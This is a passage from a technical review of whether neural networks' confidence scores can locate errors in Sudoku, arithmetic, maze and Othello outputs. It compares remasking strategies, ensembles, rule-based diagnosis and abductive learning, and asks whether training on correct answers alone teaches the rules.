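Xu and colleagues treat these fixed rules as deterministic, so no noise disturbs the ranking. That fits Mohamud and colleagues' finding and probably explains why the highest probability did as well as the margin. The three confidence orders were also about equally similar to the human order. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (full agreement), highest probability scored 0.514, margin 0.516 and entropy 0.513.

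The human order did worse because the original network's predictions were less reliable in that order than in the one based on its own confidence. The human order itself was sound. When Xu and colleagues trained the network further on grids filled in that order, it solved 97.8% of puzzles using it.

Kim and No found the same advantage over orders taken from Sudoku-solving programs. Their network, trained on a harder collection of puzzles, got 62.9% of the blank cells right when it filled the cell with the highest confidence first, compared with 57.8% and 58.1% for two solver orders and 56.5% for a random order. These are shares of cells, so they aren't comparable with the shares of solved puzzles above.

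The advantage disappeared on the hardest 1% of puzzles, where confidence order got 35.7% of the blank cells right and random order 37.0%. A fast solver had needed at least 102 guesses for each of these puzzles. One likely reason is that few of their cells follow from simple deductions, leaving few easy cells to fill first. Kim and No also looked at puzzles in which the solver's logical techniques had failed on nearly all the blank cells. Confidence order kept a small lead on these, 40.7% against 38.2%.

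Confidence can also fail on Sudoku when the model is large but not specialized. *Where-to-Unmask* (2026) tested two general diffusion language models on Sudoku. When the next cell was chosen by highest probability, LLaDA-8B solved 10.5% of puzzles and Dream-7B solved 21.0%. When it was chosen by margin, both solved 11.0%. Both solved 99.5% when the program used the correct answers to choose the next cell. The models still filled each cell with the digit they gave the highest probability, so at nearly every stage that digit was correct for at least one blank cell, but the usual scores didn't identify that cell.

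No one can use such an order in practice, but it shows how much a better score could gain. The learned orders in the two tables achieve some of that gain. Both use a small extra network that takes the model's hidden states as input and is trained on solved grids, without any rules. Mohamud and colleagues' version gained only about one percentage point over the highest probability, while Xu and colleagues' gained almost ten. The highest probability therefore leaves out much more information in some networks than in others.

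### Choosing which cells to take back

In all these experiments, a digit stays in place once the program has written it. Remasking turns filled cells back into blanks so that the network can predict them again. This requires something closer to error localization, because the program has to pick out which of its own digits may be wrong.

Zhou, Wu and Zanette (2026), in *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference*, found that confidence was a poor guide to this choice. They used puzzles that had forced a fast solver to backtrack more than ten times. Their program has the network predict a complete grid, keeps a random selection of cells, blanks the others and has the network predict again. It repeats this until the predicted grid stays the same several times in a row or it reaches a set limit. It then blanks a slightly smaller share of cells and repeats the process, until no blanks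 are left.

For comparison, they ran the same program but blanked the cells the network was least confident about instead of random ones. The budget is the number of repeats allowed for each fraction of cells blanked. The figures in brackets are the average number of network runs per puzzle.

| Budget | Solved, blanking low-confidence cells | Solved, blanking random cells |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68.7% (751) | 65.8% (1,050) |
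| 32 | 69.0% (990) | 75.6% (1,477) |
| 64 | 69.5% (1,356) | 85.4% (2,412) |
| 128 | 69.3% (2,212) | 92.9% (3,552) |
| 256 | 69.6% (3,271) | 97.5% (5,742) |

The budget rose 16-fold, but the actual number of network runs rose only four- to fivefold, because the program often stopped early. The extra runs used by random remasking don't explain its lead. It solved 85.4% of puzzles with 2,412 runs, while low-confidence remasking solved 69.6% with 3,271.

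This is the strongest evidence against the confidence score among the masked diffusion experiments. It is stronger because Zhou and colleagues had trained this network on its own mistakes, so it could also overwrite the digits the program kept. But the experiment measures solving, not how well confidence locates errors. Zhou and colleagues don't report what share of the blanked cells were wrong, and the low-confidence cells may well have included more errors than a random selection of the same size.

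A method that locates errors better can still solve fewer puzzles if it misses the same errors every time. Suppose a grid has five wrong digits, and each round blanks a random half of the cells. All five are blanked together in one round out of 32 on average, so the chance of this happening at least once is 40% in 16 rounds and 99.97% in 256. Now suppose another method always blanks the same four errors and leaves the fifth, in which the network is confident. Its recall is 80% in every round, compared with an average of 50% for the random method, but it never removes all five errors.

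The real program is less rigid than this, since the confidence scores change as the grid changes. But it always writes the most probable digit, so with low-confidence remasking the procedure is deterministic, and if a partly blank grid recurs at the same stage, the same steps follow. As the budget grew, the number of network runs kept rising but accuracy stayed flat, which suggests that many grids kept changing without getting closer to a solution.

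### Filling compared with taking back

The same paper also has a result that favours confidence. During training, Zhou and colleagues filled grids step by step and had the network learn from the partly filled ones. The finished network solved 97.5% of puzzles if they had filled the cells with the highest confidence first, and 85.5% if they had filled cells at random. Confidence was therefore a good guide to which cells to fill, even though it was a poor guide to which ones to take back on the same puzzles and with the same network design.

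One reason is that filling is an easier test. The program needs only one safe cell at a time and can leave low-confidence cells for later, so only the top of the ranking has to be reliable. Taking back requires finding all the errors, including those in the middle of the ranking or near the top. Hu and colleagues' confidence method, for example, still missed 6.8% of the errors when it flagged 40% of the grid. Such errors don't affect a rule that only picks the safest blank cell, unless they are at the very top.

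A score's usefulness also depends on when the network computes it. For a blank cell, the confidence reflects everything now visible. Ordinary training doesn't teach a masked diffusion model to score cells that are already filled, so a program that needs a score for one usually has to use the confidence from when it filled the cell. *Binary Discrete Diffusion* (2026) does this for masked diffusion models. The network computed that score when less of the grid was known, so later digits that contradict the cell don't lower it. Outdated scores can't explain Zhou and colleagues' result, however, because they trained their network on filled cells as well.

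A third difficulty is that a network can be confident when it makes a mistake. Kim and No showed this by having networks add two 32-digit numbers, a task where the correct order for filling in the digits is known. A digit of the sum can depend on a carry that passes through many columns, but a network can usually predict the carry from the nearest columns. When LLaDA-8B filled in its most confident digit first, it got 17 of 200 sums with long carry chains wrong. When it worked from right to left, as people do on paper, it got none wrong. In 15 of the 17 failures, the digit just above the carry chain was wrong, and the model had given these digits an average probability of 0.96. Low-confidence remasking is unlikely to select a digit with that score.

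Confidence may still be useful for remasking if it only changes the odds that a cell is reopened, because a confident mistake can then still be reviewed, which a fixed cut-off would prevent. *Binary Discrete Diffusion* describes a different kind of diffusion model that can use confidence this way. With this setting, the model solved 95.2% of the Sudoku puzzles in a validation set. That figure alone doesn't show that confidence helped, since the puzzles were different from Zhou and colleagues', and purely random reopening solved 97.5% of theirs. It does show that using confidence to choose what to reopen doesn't always keep accuracy near 70%.

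### Ensembles and repeated predictions

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. Averaging their probabilities for a grid can reveal errors that no single network's score would show.

Suppose four networks predict the digit in a cell. In one case, each gives 4 and 7 a probability of 0.50. In another, two networks are certain of 4 and two are certain of 7. The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, 0.50 for each digit, with an entropy of 0.69. The individual networks have an average entropy of 0.69 in the first case and 0 in the second. Subtracting this average from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives a measure of disagreement, which is 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. In the second case, at least two networks are wrong with complete confidence, and we can detect this only by comparing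 the networks' predictions.

An ensemble's confidence can reveal errors only if its networks make different mistakes. The errors in addition suggest that different networks sometimes make the same one. Kim and No's small networks, with 350,000 parameters and trained only on sums, tended to guess the carry from nearby digits, and so did LLaDA-8B, which has eight billion parameters and was trained on general text. An ensemble of such networks could agree on a wrong digit and give it a high average probability. If Hu and colleagues are right that networks pick up accidental patterns from the solutions, networks trained on the same solutions could also share those patterns.

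Repeated sampling needs only one network. The program solves the same puzzle several times with different random choices, and each cell's score is the share of runs that agree on a digit. Ten runs give only a rough score. If a digit would appear in 90% of a very large number of runs, its share in ten runs has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

Random remasking already includes a simple form of this idea, since the program stops at a given stage once several predictions in a row agree despite different random blanks. Zhou and colleagues tested this stopping rule. At the largest budget, the program solved 97.5% of puzzles with the rule. Without it, the program ran the network almost four times as often but solved only 93.3%. Agreement between repeated predictions was a useful sign that a grid was correct, and continuing after that point did more harm than good. The sign applies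 to the whole grid and does not locate errors within it, although one could count how often each cell changes and flag the least stable ones.

A program can also check a finished output one element at a time. It hides one element, lets the network predict it from all the others, and records the probability the network gave to the hidden element. This should work very well for a Sudoku grid with a single wrong digit, because the other eight cells in the row leave only one possibility. Kim and No tried the method on sums, where each round takes 33 network predictions for a 33-digit answer. They used a network whose training had followed its own confidence, and which got 9.2% of the sums with the longest carry chains wrong. Hiding each digit in turn corrected nearly all of these errors, while several faster remasking methods, including one that targeted low-confidence digits, left errors in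 place.

The same method made no meaningful difference on mazes, where the network marks the cells on the path from start to goal. In 80% of the failures that Kim and No analysed, the wrong cells formed one continuous stretch. Hiding one of them left its wrong neighbours visible, and the network could use those to predict the same wrong label again.

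## The case for finding suspects by rules and ranking them by confidence

The third position is that a program should use broken rules to find suspect cells and confidence scores to choose among them. A broken rule proves that at least one of the cells involved is wrong but doesn't show which. Confidence scores can single out individual cells, though a score doesn't prove whether a cell is right or wrong.

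### How a broken rule changes the odds

Suppose two cells in a column must hold a 4 and a 7, because the other seven digits are already in place. A program that reads handwritten digits reads both as 4s. It gives the upper cell a 0.99 probability of being a 4 and 0.01 of being a 7, and the lower cell 0.90 and 0.10. If mistakes in the two cells are independent, we can multiply the upper cell's probabilities by the lower cell's to get the probability of each combination.

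| Upper cell | Lower cell | Probability before the rule | Allowed by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891 | no |
| 4 | 7 | 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099 | yes |
| 7 | 4 | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 | yes |
| 7 | 7 | 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 | no |

The probabilities of the two allowed combinations add up to 0.108. The lower cell is wrong in the combination with probability 0.099, so its chance of being wrong is 0.099 / 0.108, or about 92%, up from 10% before we applied the rule. The upper cell's chance of being wrong rises from 1% to about 8%.

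The result depends on the two cells' relative confidence. A cell with a confidence of 0.99 becomes the main suspect, at 91%, if it clashes with a cell at 0.999. A cut-off would keep both, so comparing clashing cells can find some of the confident errors that Hu and colleagues' confidence method missed.

If both cells have 0.90 confidence, each has a 50% chance of being wrong. The rule makes both much more suspect, but there is no reason to pick one over the other. And if the upper cell is really the 7, the scores point to the wrong cell. A program that then changes the lower cell to a 7 produces a column that obeys the rule but has two wrong digits instead of one. With calibrated probabilities, this happens in 8% of such clashes.

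### Conflicts and minimal diagnoses

A large output can break many rules at once, and one wrong element may be involved in several of them. Engineers have the same problem with a faulty device, where any of several parts could have caused a wrong reading at one point. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, and de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, independently worked out a theory for this problem, now called model-based diagnosis.

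In this theory, a conflict is a set of parts that cannot all be working, given how the device behaves. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts whose failure would explain the behaviour if all other parts work, so removing any part from the set would leave something unexplained. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets H that contain at least one member of every conflict S (H ∩ S ≠ ∅).

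In Sudoku, the parts are the digits in the cells, and a faulty part is a wrong digit. Take a 4×4 grid, in which every row, column and 2×2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4. A digit reader has found three clues:

| 4 | | | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | | |
| | | | |
| **4** | | | |

The 4s in the top row form one conflict and the 4s in the left column form another. The top-left cell belongs to both. So the two diagnoses are that the top-left 4 is wrong or that the other two 4s are both wrong.

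Reiter's method finds these without testing every set of cells. It starts from one conflict, such as the top row. One of the two digits there must be wrong, so the search splits in two. If the top-left digit is wrong, no conflict remains, so that digit alone is the first diagnosis. If the top-right digit is wrong, the conflict in the left column remains and the search splits again. Adding the bottom-left digit to the top-right one gives the other diagnosis. Adding the top-left digit instead gives a set that contains the first diagnosis, so the search drops that set. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that Reiter's published procedure can miss diagnoses, and corrected it.

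### Ranking the diagnoses

Reiter notes that people usually judge a single fault more likely than several, because they expect parts to fail independently. The formula that de Kleer and Williams use for a diagnosis D also assumes independence:

p(D) = ∏ pᵢ (for parts i in D) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) (for all other parts)

Here pᵢ is the chance that part i is faulty. For a Sudoku cell, we can use one minus its confidence. The table applies the formula to the 4×4 grid and compares the two diagnoses.

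| Confidence in the three 4s | Only top-left wrong | Top-right and bottom-left wrong | Share of the first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for each | 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0451 | 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0024 | 95% |
| 0.99 for top-left, 0.90 for the others | 0.01 × 0.90² = 0.0081 | 0.99 × 0.10² = 0.0099 | 45% |

When the confidences are equal, the overlap alone is enough for the rules to locate the error in the top-left digit, and the scores add nothing. In the second row, the top-left digit is ten times less likely to be misread than either of the others, but the two diagnoses are almost equally probable because the alternative requires two mistakes. The smallest diagnosis is no longer the most probable, so a program that always picks the smallest repair would choose differently from one that uses the probabilities.

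The independence assumption matters a lot. Suppose the top-right and bottom-left digits are each wrong 10% of the time, but always together, perhaps because a network inferred both from the same misread clue. The second diagnosis then has a probability of 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099, and the first has 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. The first diagnosis's share drops from 45% to 8%, although no confidence score has changed. De Kleer and Williams point out that their approach could cover dependent faults, but only with a very large amount of data.

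When the probabilities don't single out one diagnosis, another measurement can help. De Kleer and Williams' program, the General Diagnostic Engine, picks the measurement expected to reduce the entropy of the remaining diagnoses the most. In their example, a circuit has three multipliers and two adders, each with a 1% chance of being faulty. Both outputs should be 12, but one is 10. Given both outputs, the program's two leading diagnoses are a faulty adder and a faulty multiplier, at 48% each. A measurement between those two parts raises the probability that the adder is faulty to 94%.

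In this example, however, the adder works. Two other parts are faulty, and their effects cancel out at the output that reads 12. Two more measurements are needed to raise the probability of the correct diagnosis to 97%. De Kleer and Williams deliberately chose an unusual fault, but it shows that a diagnosis can be consistent with every observation, have a probability of 94%, and still be wrong. In Sudoku, having a person check one of the suspect cells is the equivalent of taking another measurement.

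### The most probable grid that obeys the rules

A program can also skip the list of diagnoses and look directly for the most probable complete grid that satisfies all the rules. Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving*, did this for visual Sudoku. Their digit reader gives the solver nine probabilities for each clue instead of one digit. The solver then chooses the digits dᵢ that maximize

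Σ log pᵢ(dᵢ)

where the sum runs over the clues and the completed grid must obey the rules of Sudoku. Maximizing this sum is the same as maximizing the product of the probabilities. In the two-cell example, reading the lower cell as a 7 costs 2.31 units in total (−log 0.99 − log 0.10), while reading the upper cell as a 7 costs 4.71, so the solver changes the lower cell. The method described in *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning* uses the same kind of penalty, but has to learn the rules.

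Mulamba and colleagues tested 3,000 of the *SATNet* boards. For comparison, they also gave the solver only the most probable digit for each clue.

| Method | Clues read correctly | Boards solved | Time per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable digit for each clue, then solver | 94.75% | 14.67% | 0.01 s |
| Most probable grid that obeys the rules | 99.69% | 92.33% | 0.79 s |
| The same, if the clues allow only one solution | 99.72% | 92.93% | 0.83 s |

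The method in the last row uses the fact that a proper puzzle has exactly one solution. After finding the most probable grid, the program keeps only its clues and checks whether they allow a second solution. If they do, the program rules out that reading of the clues and searches again. This solved 18 more boards.

The digit reader alone misread about 5,700 clues, and the final method read 5,361 more clues correctly than it did. With a better reader, which read 99.38% of clues correctly, the solver alone completed 80.1% of boards and the combined method completed 99.6%. The version that solved 99.4% of boards, according to AbdAlmageed, is a later one from 2024.

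These results aren't directly comparable with the 64.3% that Hu and colleagues got by blanking low-confidence cells, because Mulamba and colleagues' program uses only the cells that contain a clue.

The experiment doesn't separate what the rules contribute from what the probabilities contribute. Mulamba and colleagues don't report results for a solver that ignores the probabilities and changes as few clues as possible, which would be a useful comparison. They do report that, on the boards the solver got right, it gave about 5.2% of the clues a digit other than the reader's first choice, and in 71% of those cases it chose the reader's second choice. If the order of the other eight digits carried no information, this would be 12.5%. The probabilities therefore helped the solver find the correct digit in a misread cell, but it's unclear how much they helped it find which cells were misread.

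Rules can lead the solver to change the wrong cells when it is limited to the reader's most probable digits. With three digits allowed per clue, the solver found a valid grid for 99.8% of the boards, but only 77.2% of the boards were right. On most of the others, the correct digit for some clue was probably not among the three, so the solver changed other clues until the grid obeyed the rules. With all nine digits allowed, 92.9% of the boards were right. The rest also obeyed the rules, so checking the rules again could not reveal their errors.

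### Independence and calibration in this method

The sum of log probabilities gives the most probable grid only if the reader's mistakes are independent. Mulamba and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the reader processes each picture separately, and their results support it. Boards have 36.2 clues on average, so a reader with 94.75% accuracy and independent mistakes would get all the clues right on 0.9475³⁶·² = 14.2% of boards. The solver alone completed 14.67%. For the better reader, the same calculation gives 80.0%, and the actual figure was 80.1%.

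The assumption fits this dataset well because each clue is a separate picture from a large collection. It may fit less well when all the digits come from one page, as they do in *Sudoku Assistant* (Guns, Gamba and colleagues, 2024), a phone app that combines machine learning with a solver to read and explain pen-and-paper puzzles. In a photograph, a shadow can affect several neighbouring cells, and a person whose 7s look like 1s will write them that way throughout the grid. The assumption is weaker still for cells that a network fills in itself, since one wrong digit often leads to others.

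Calibration matters because the solver chooses between a less likely reading of one clue and a less likely reading of another. If the reader in the two-cell example is overconfident and needs a temperature of 2 to be calibrated, the lower cell's chance of being wrong is 77% instead of 92%. It is still the main suspect, but the difference matters to a person deciding whether to check both cells.

Temperature scaling can't change which grid the solver picks, however. After scaling, the log probability of digit k in cell i is

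log pᵢ(k) = zᵢₖ / T − log Σⱼ exp(zᵢⱼ / T)

where zᵢₖ is the logit. The last term is the same whichever digit the solver chooses for the cell, so it has no effect on the comparison between grids. What remains is the sum of the chosen logits divided by T, and dividing every total by the same positive number leaves the order of the grids unchanged. This differs from ranking cells by their highest probability, where a change of temperature can swap two cells.

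Mulamba and colleagues' results did improve with calibration, from 92.9% to 94.3% of boards. They compared temperature scaling with two more flexible methods, and matrix scaling fitted best. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned constant to each, so it can make 7 more probable whenever the reader gives 1 a high logit. It also raised the reader's accuracy on test pictures from 96.75% to 96.93%. The extra boards are therefore evidence that improving the nine probabilities for each clue helps, but not that calibration helps in the narrow sense of matching the top probability to the accuracy.

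### Abductive learning's search for a repair

Abductive learning, the framework that Hu and colleagues build on, uses rules to correct a network's outputs while the network is still learning. *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to pictures of equations made of the symbols 0, 1, + and =. The training data label each equation as correct or incorrect but don't identify the symbols or the rules of calculation.

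At the start, the network may read all five symbols of an equation as 1. No rule of calculation fits "1 1 1 1 1", because it contains no operator. The program therefore blanks some symbols, such as the second and fourth, and a reasoning program looks for replacements that would make the equation valid. It finds "1 + 1 = 1", along with a rule that 1 plus 1 equals 1. The network then trains on the corrected symbols, and the process repeats.

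The difficult part is choosing what to blank. If the program blanked everything, the reasoning program could always find a valid equation, but it would have nothing to do with the pictures, and the number of possible answers would grow exponentially. Dai and colleagues therefore limit how many symbols the program may revise, and search for the revisions that make as many training equations as possible consistent with the rules. The limit favours small repairs, just as Reiter's theory favours minimal diagnoses.

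Even with such a limit, the number of sets to try grows quickly. A Sudoku grid with 81 cells has 81 sets of one cell, 3,240 sets of two, 25.6 million sets of five and 261 billion sets of nine. The total over all sizes is 2⁸¹. In Hu and colleagues' test with printed digits, the solver MiniSAT needed about 0.23 milliseconds per puzzle. At that speed, trying every set of two cells would take less than a second, every set of five about an hour and a half, and every set of nine almost two years.

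The solver accounts for most of this cost. Jia, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction*, write the total time as

T = T(network) + N × T(solver)

where N is the number of sets that the program tries for each run of the network. Older search methods often needed hundreds of tries. According to Jia and colleagues, these methods wasted many of them because they started from a random set, ignored the network's probabilities and the relations between symbols, and learned nothing from earlier repairs.

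In Jia and colleagues' alternative, a second network uses the first network's probabilities for the whole sequence to estimate the chance that each symbol is wrong. The program then lists the most probable sets of wrong symbols in order. Suppose three symbols have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The chance that only the third is wrong is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, and the chance that only the second and third are wrong is 0.108. If the output has already broken a rule, the program should blank the third symbol first and, if that fails, the second and third together. The program can list the most probable sets without calculating all of them. For 81 symbols and ten tries, this takes about 1,400 steps, ignoring constant factors. Hu and colleagues' Abductive Reflection goes further and uses a single prediction with one call to the solver.

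Conflicts can also shorten the search. Nine separate clashes between pairs of cells have only 2⁹ = 512 minimal diagnoses, compared with 261 billion possible sets of nine cells. But real conflicts often involve more than two cells, because a grid with no duplicates can still be impossible to complete. The scores would also still have to identify the wrong cell in each clash. If they did so 92% of the time, as in the two-cell example, they would identify all nine in only 46% of cases.

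The solver that Mulamba and colleagues used builds grids step by step instead of listing sets of cells. It abandons a partial grid once the penalties are too high for it to beat the best grid so far. This took under a second per board on a laptop, but the speed depends on good probabilities. With less accurate readers, whose probabilities were more evenly spread, the search took about ten times as long. At the start of abductive learning, when the network has learned almost nothing, its probabilities may do little to narrow the search.

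### Ranking repairs by similarity

Confidence can also mislead the search at this early stage. Several repairs may satisfy the rules, and the network trains on whichever one the program picks. If the program picks the repair to which the network assigns the highest probability, an untrained network can learn from its own mistakes. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Abductive Learning by Similarity-based Consistency Optimization*, therefore rank repairs by how similar the pictures are.

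In their example, the pictures show 2 + 9 = 11, but the network reads 2 + 9 = 10. The rules of arithmetic allow at least three repairs that change one digit: 1 + 9 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 2 + 9 = 11. The last two pictures look alike and the others don't, which suggests that the last two show the same digit. Of the three repairs, only 2 + 9 = 11 ends in two identical digits.

To turn this into a score, Huang and colleagues take each picture's average distance to pictures with a different label, subtract its average distance to pictures with the same label, and average the result over all pictures. If the last two digits are 0.1 apart and every other pair is 0.8 apart, then 2 + 9 = 11 scores 0.70 and 1 + 9 = 10 scores −0.15, counting only the four digits. A single equation often has too few repeated digits for this, so the program compares several equations at once and keeps only the best few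 combinations at each step. The distances can come from a network that has learned to group pictures without labels.

Huang and colleagues compared their similarity method with one that samples repairs according to the network's probabilities. The networks had to learn the symbols in arithmetic formulas without labels for the individual pictures. With handwritten symbols, the similarity method reached an accuracy of 99.9% and the other method 99.6%. With photographs of objects instead, they reached 88.4% and 66.0%. On a simpler addition task with photographs, the two were about equal, at 88.9% and 88.7%. Similarity made a large difference only on the hardest task, where an untrained network's probabilities are least useful. These accuracies were measured after training, so they don't show how often each method picked the right symbols to revise.

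The same idea could help with the Sudoku clash in which both 4s have a confidence of 0.90. A board with 36 clues has about four pictures of each digit, so a program could check which of the two suspects looks more like the other 7s. It can also combine Huang and colleagues' score with confidence. But if the network filled in an empty cell from the digits around it, there is no picture to compare, so the program can use only the rules and the network's own calculations.

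## Whether training on correct answers alone can tie confidence to rules

Hu and colleagues blame the confident errors in their experiment on training that leaves out the rules. Their argument has four steps:

1. Ordinary training minimizes a loss with one term for each cell, −log pᵢ(yᵢ), where pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct digit yᵢ.
2. No term refers to a row, column or box, or compares the answer in one cell with the answer in another.
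3. The network therefore learns whatever patterns help to predict digits, accidental ones included.
4. Its confidence depends on those patterns, so it has no link to whether an answer breaks a rule.

The first two steps describe ordinary training, and the third is plausible. The fourth doesn't follow, because the rules are also patterns in the solutions and, unlike the accidental patterns, they hold in every grid.

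The conclusion can also be stated in three strengths: confidence cannot track the rules, need not track them, or often does not. Hu and colleagues make the second claim when they write that low confidence "does not necessarily" indicate an inconsistency. But their explanation, that networks "cannot explicitly utilize symbolic knowledge" during training, suggests the first.

### What separate probabilities leave out

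The best support for the argument is that a separate probability for each cell can't express how two cells depend on each other. Suppose two empty cells in a row must hold a 4 and a 7, and the network can't tell in which order. If each order is right half the time, a probability of 0.5 for each digit in each cell is perfectly calibrated. But a program that draws the two digits independently will write two 4s or two 7s half the time. Those pairs break the rule against repeating a digit in a row, yet they get the same scores, 0.5 and 0.5, as pairs that obey it.

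Most programs write the most probable digit instead of drawing one at random. With two cells this avoids the clash, except in an exact tie, because any lean towards 4 in one cell means an equal lean towards 7 in the other. With three cells it may not. Here the cells must hold 1, 2 and 3 in some order:

| | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
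| Cell B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cell C | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A mixture of the six valid orders produces exactly these numbers, so the numbers can all be correct even though the program writes a 1 in both A and B.

Forcing such a network to obey the rule causes the opposite problem. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, discuss two pictures that each show a 0 or a 1, with a rule that they must differ. If the network gives the first picture a probability p of being a 1 and the second a probability q, its chance of obeying the rule is

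p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

This equals 1 only if one of the two probabilities is 0 and the other is 1, so the network must be certain of one order even when both are equally likely.

This limit applies to networks that output all cells at once, such as Hu and colleagues'. Van Krieken and colleagues avoid it with a masked diffusion model. Once such a model has written the 4 in one cell, it can give the 7 a probability of 1 in the other.

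The limit also doesn't explain confident errors. At most one of two cells in a row can hold a 4. In any mixture of valid grids, the share with a 4 in the first cell and the share with a 4 in the second therefore add up to at most 1. If a network's probabilities matched some mixture of valid grids, two clashing digits could never both have a confidence above 0.5, and every duplicate would include at least one doubtful cell. Two clashing 4s at 0.9 each mean that the network has learned the wrong probabilities. (A digit reader that looks at one picture at a time is different, because each of its probabilities ignores the rest of the board.)

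### Calibrated on average but wrong inside a broken rule

Calibration doesn't rule out such pairs, because it only concerns average accuracy over all elements with the same score. If 1,000 cells have a confidence of 0.9 and 900 of them are right, the scores are calibrated, even if 120 of the cells form 60 clashing pairs. At most one cell in each pair can be right, so at least 60 of the 120 are wrong, and these can be among the 100 errors expected at that confidence.

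| Group | Cells | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a clashing pair | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| All others | 880 | 40 | 95.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

The expected calibration error for these cells is zero, yet the score is 40 percentage points too high for the cells in a clash and slightly too low for the rest. Calibrating the two groups separately would make the scores reflect the rule, but a program would first have to check for clashes.

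### What the lowest possible loss requires

The best reply to Hu and colleagues' argument is that a loss can depend on the rules even if its formula doesn't include them. For each cell, the expected loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true chances of each digit given the puzzle. A proper puzzle has one solution, so the true chance is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. The lowest possible loss is therefore zero, and a network reaches it on every puzzle only if it assigns a probability of 1 to every correct digit, in which case its answers obey all the rules.

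The loss also penalizes confident violations during training. If the network gives the wrong digit in a clash a probability of 0.99, the correct digit has at most 0.01, and the cell adds at least −ln 0.01 = 4.6 to the loss. A correct digit with the same confidence adds only 0.01. Whenever the network picks a wrong digit, the correct digit has a probability of at most 0.5, so the cell adds at least ln 2, or 0.69. The number of wrong cells in a grid therefore can't exceed the grid's total loss divided by 0.69. A network with an average loss of 0.01 per puzzle would make a mistake in at most 1.4% of puzzles.

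On this view, confident violations come from too little data, too small a network or too little training, not from the absence of symbols. But a network with zero loss on every puzzle makes no errors, so there are none for its confidence scores to locate. For the imperfect networks that people use, a low loss limits the number of errors without ensuring that the remaining ones have low confidence. A network can also reach zero loss on its training puzzles by memorizing them, which doesn't guarantee a low loss on new ones.

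A network may also reach the lowest loss without learning all the rules. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) trained a system to predict each cell of a solved grid from the other 80. The rule for rows is enough to fill a single missing cell, so once the system had learned it, the loss was close to zero and training had almost nothing left to correct. The system therefore never learned the rules for columns and boxes. (In other runs, it could equally learn the rule for columns or boxes first.) It failed completely on new puzzles, which require all three rules.

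Defresne and colleagues solved this by ignoring ten randomly chosen cells in each prediction, so that the rest of a cell's row was often not enough to determine its value. With 100 training grids, the system recovered all 810 pairs of cells that must differ, with no false pairs. It solved all 1,000 test puzzles, each with 17 clues, the fewest a Sudoku can have and still have only one solution.

This result shows that a small number of correct answers can contain enough information to recover the rules. It is weaker evidence about ordinary confidence scores, because the system is given each cell's coordinates, only has to output a table of penalties for pairs of cells, and relies on an exact solver to apply those penalties to new puzzles. An ordinary network has to learn both the rules and how to reason with them, and Defresne and colleagues suspect that learning to reason is harder.

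### Learning the rules of Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a better test of what an ordinary network can learn. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on move lists from 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. After training, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

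The network had not simply memorized the games. Li and colleagues chose one particular move out of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training set. The error rate on the full range of games rose only to 0.02%.

The network's probabilities follow the rules. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so an ideal network would divide its probability evenly among the legal moves and give illegal moves none. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network learns this even distribution. With ten legal moves, each would get about 0.10. A low score therefore doesn't indicate an error here unless it is close to zero, as it would be for an illegal move.

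Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured how closely a network trained only on legal moves follows the rules. The network's cumulative chance of making an illegal move reached 7.1% by move 58 of a game, or about 0.13% per move. When the network played 1,000 games by drawing moves from its probabilities, 115 contained an illegal move. They also inserted illegal moves into real games and trained a linear probe, using labelled examples of both kinds, to tell legal from illegal moves from the network's hidden states. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, although the network itself had never seen an illegal move in training. A measure that needed no labels, based on how much the hidden state changes from one move to the next, reached only about 0.68.

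This success took a lot of data. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained networks on different numbers of random games. These are the error rates for GPT-2, a small language model that they trained from scratch:

| Training games | Illegal moves when predicting one move | Illegal moves when predicting two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.2% | 76.3% |
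| 20,000 | 26.8% | 70.8% |
| 200,000 | 13.6% | 43.6% |
| 2 million | 10.4% | 29.0% |
| Full set (some 20 million) | under 0.1% | 5.2% |

The other six models tested followed much the same pattern. The loss had the same form in every row and did not include the rules, so the amount of data explains the difference, as the ideal-predictor reply predicts.

### When legal examples teach something else

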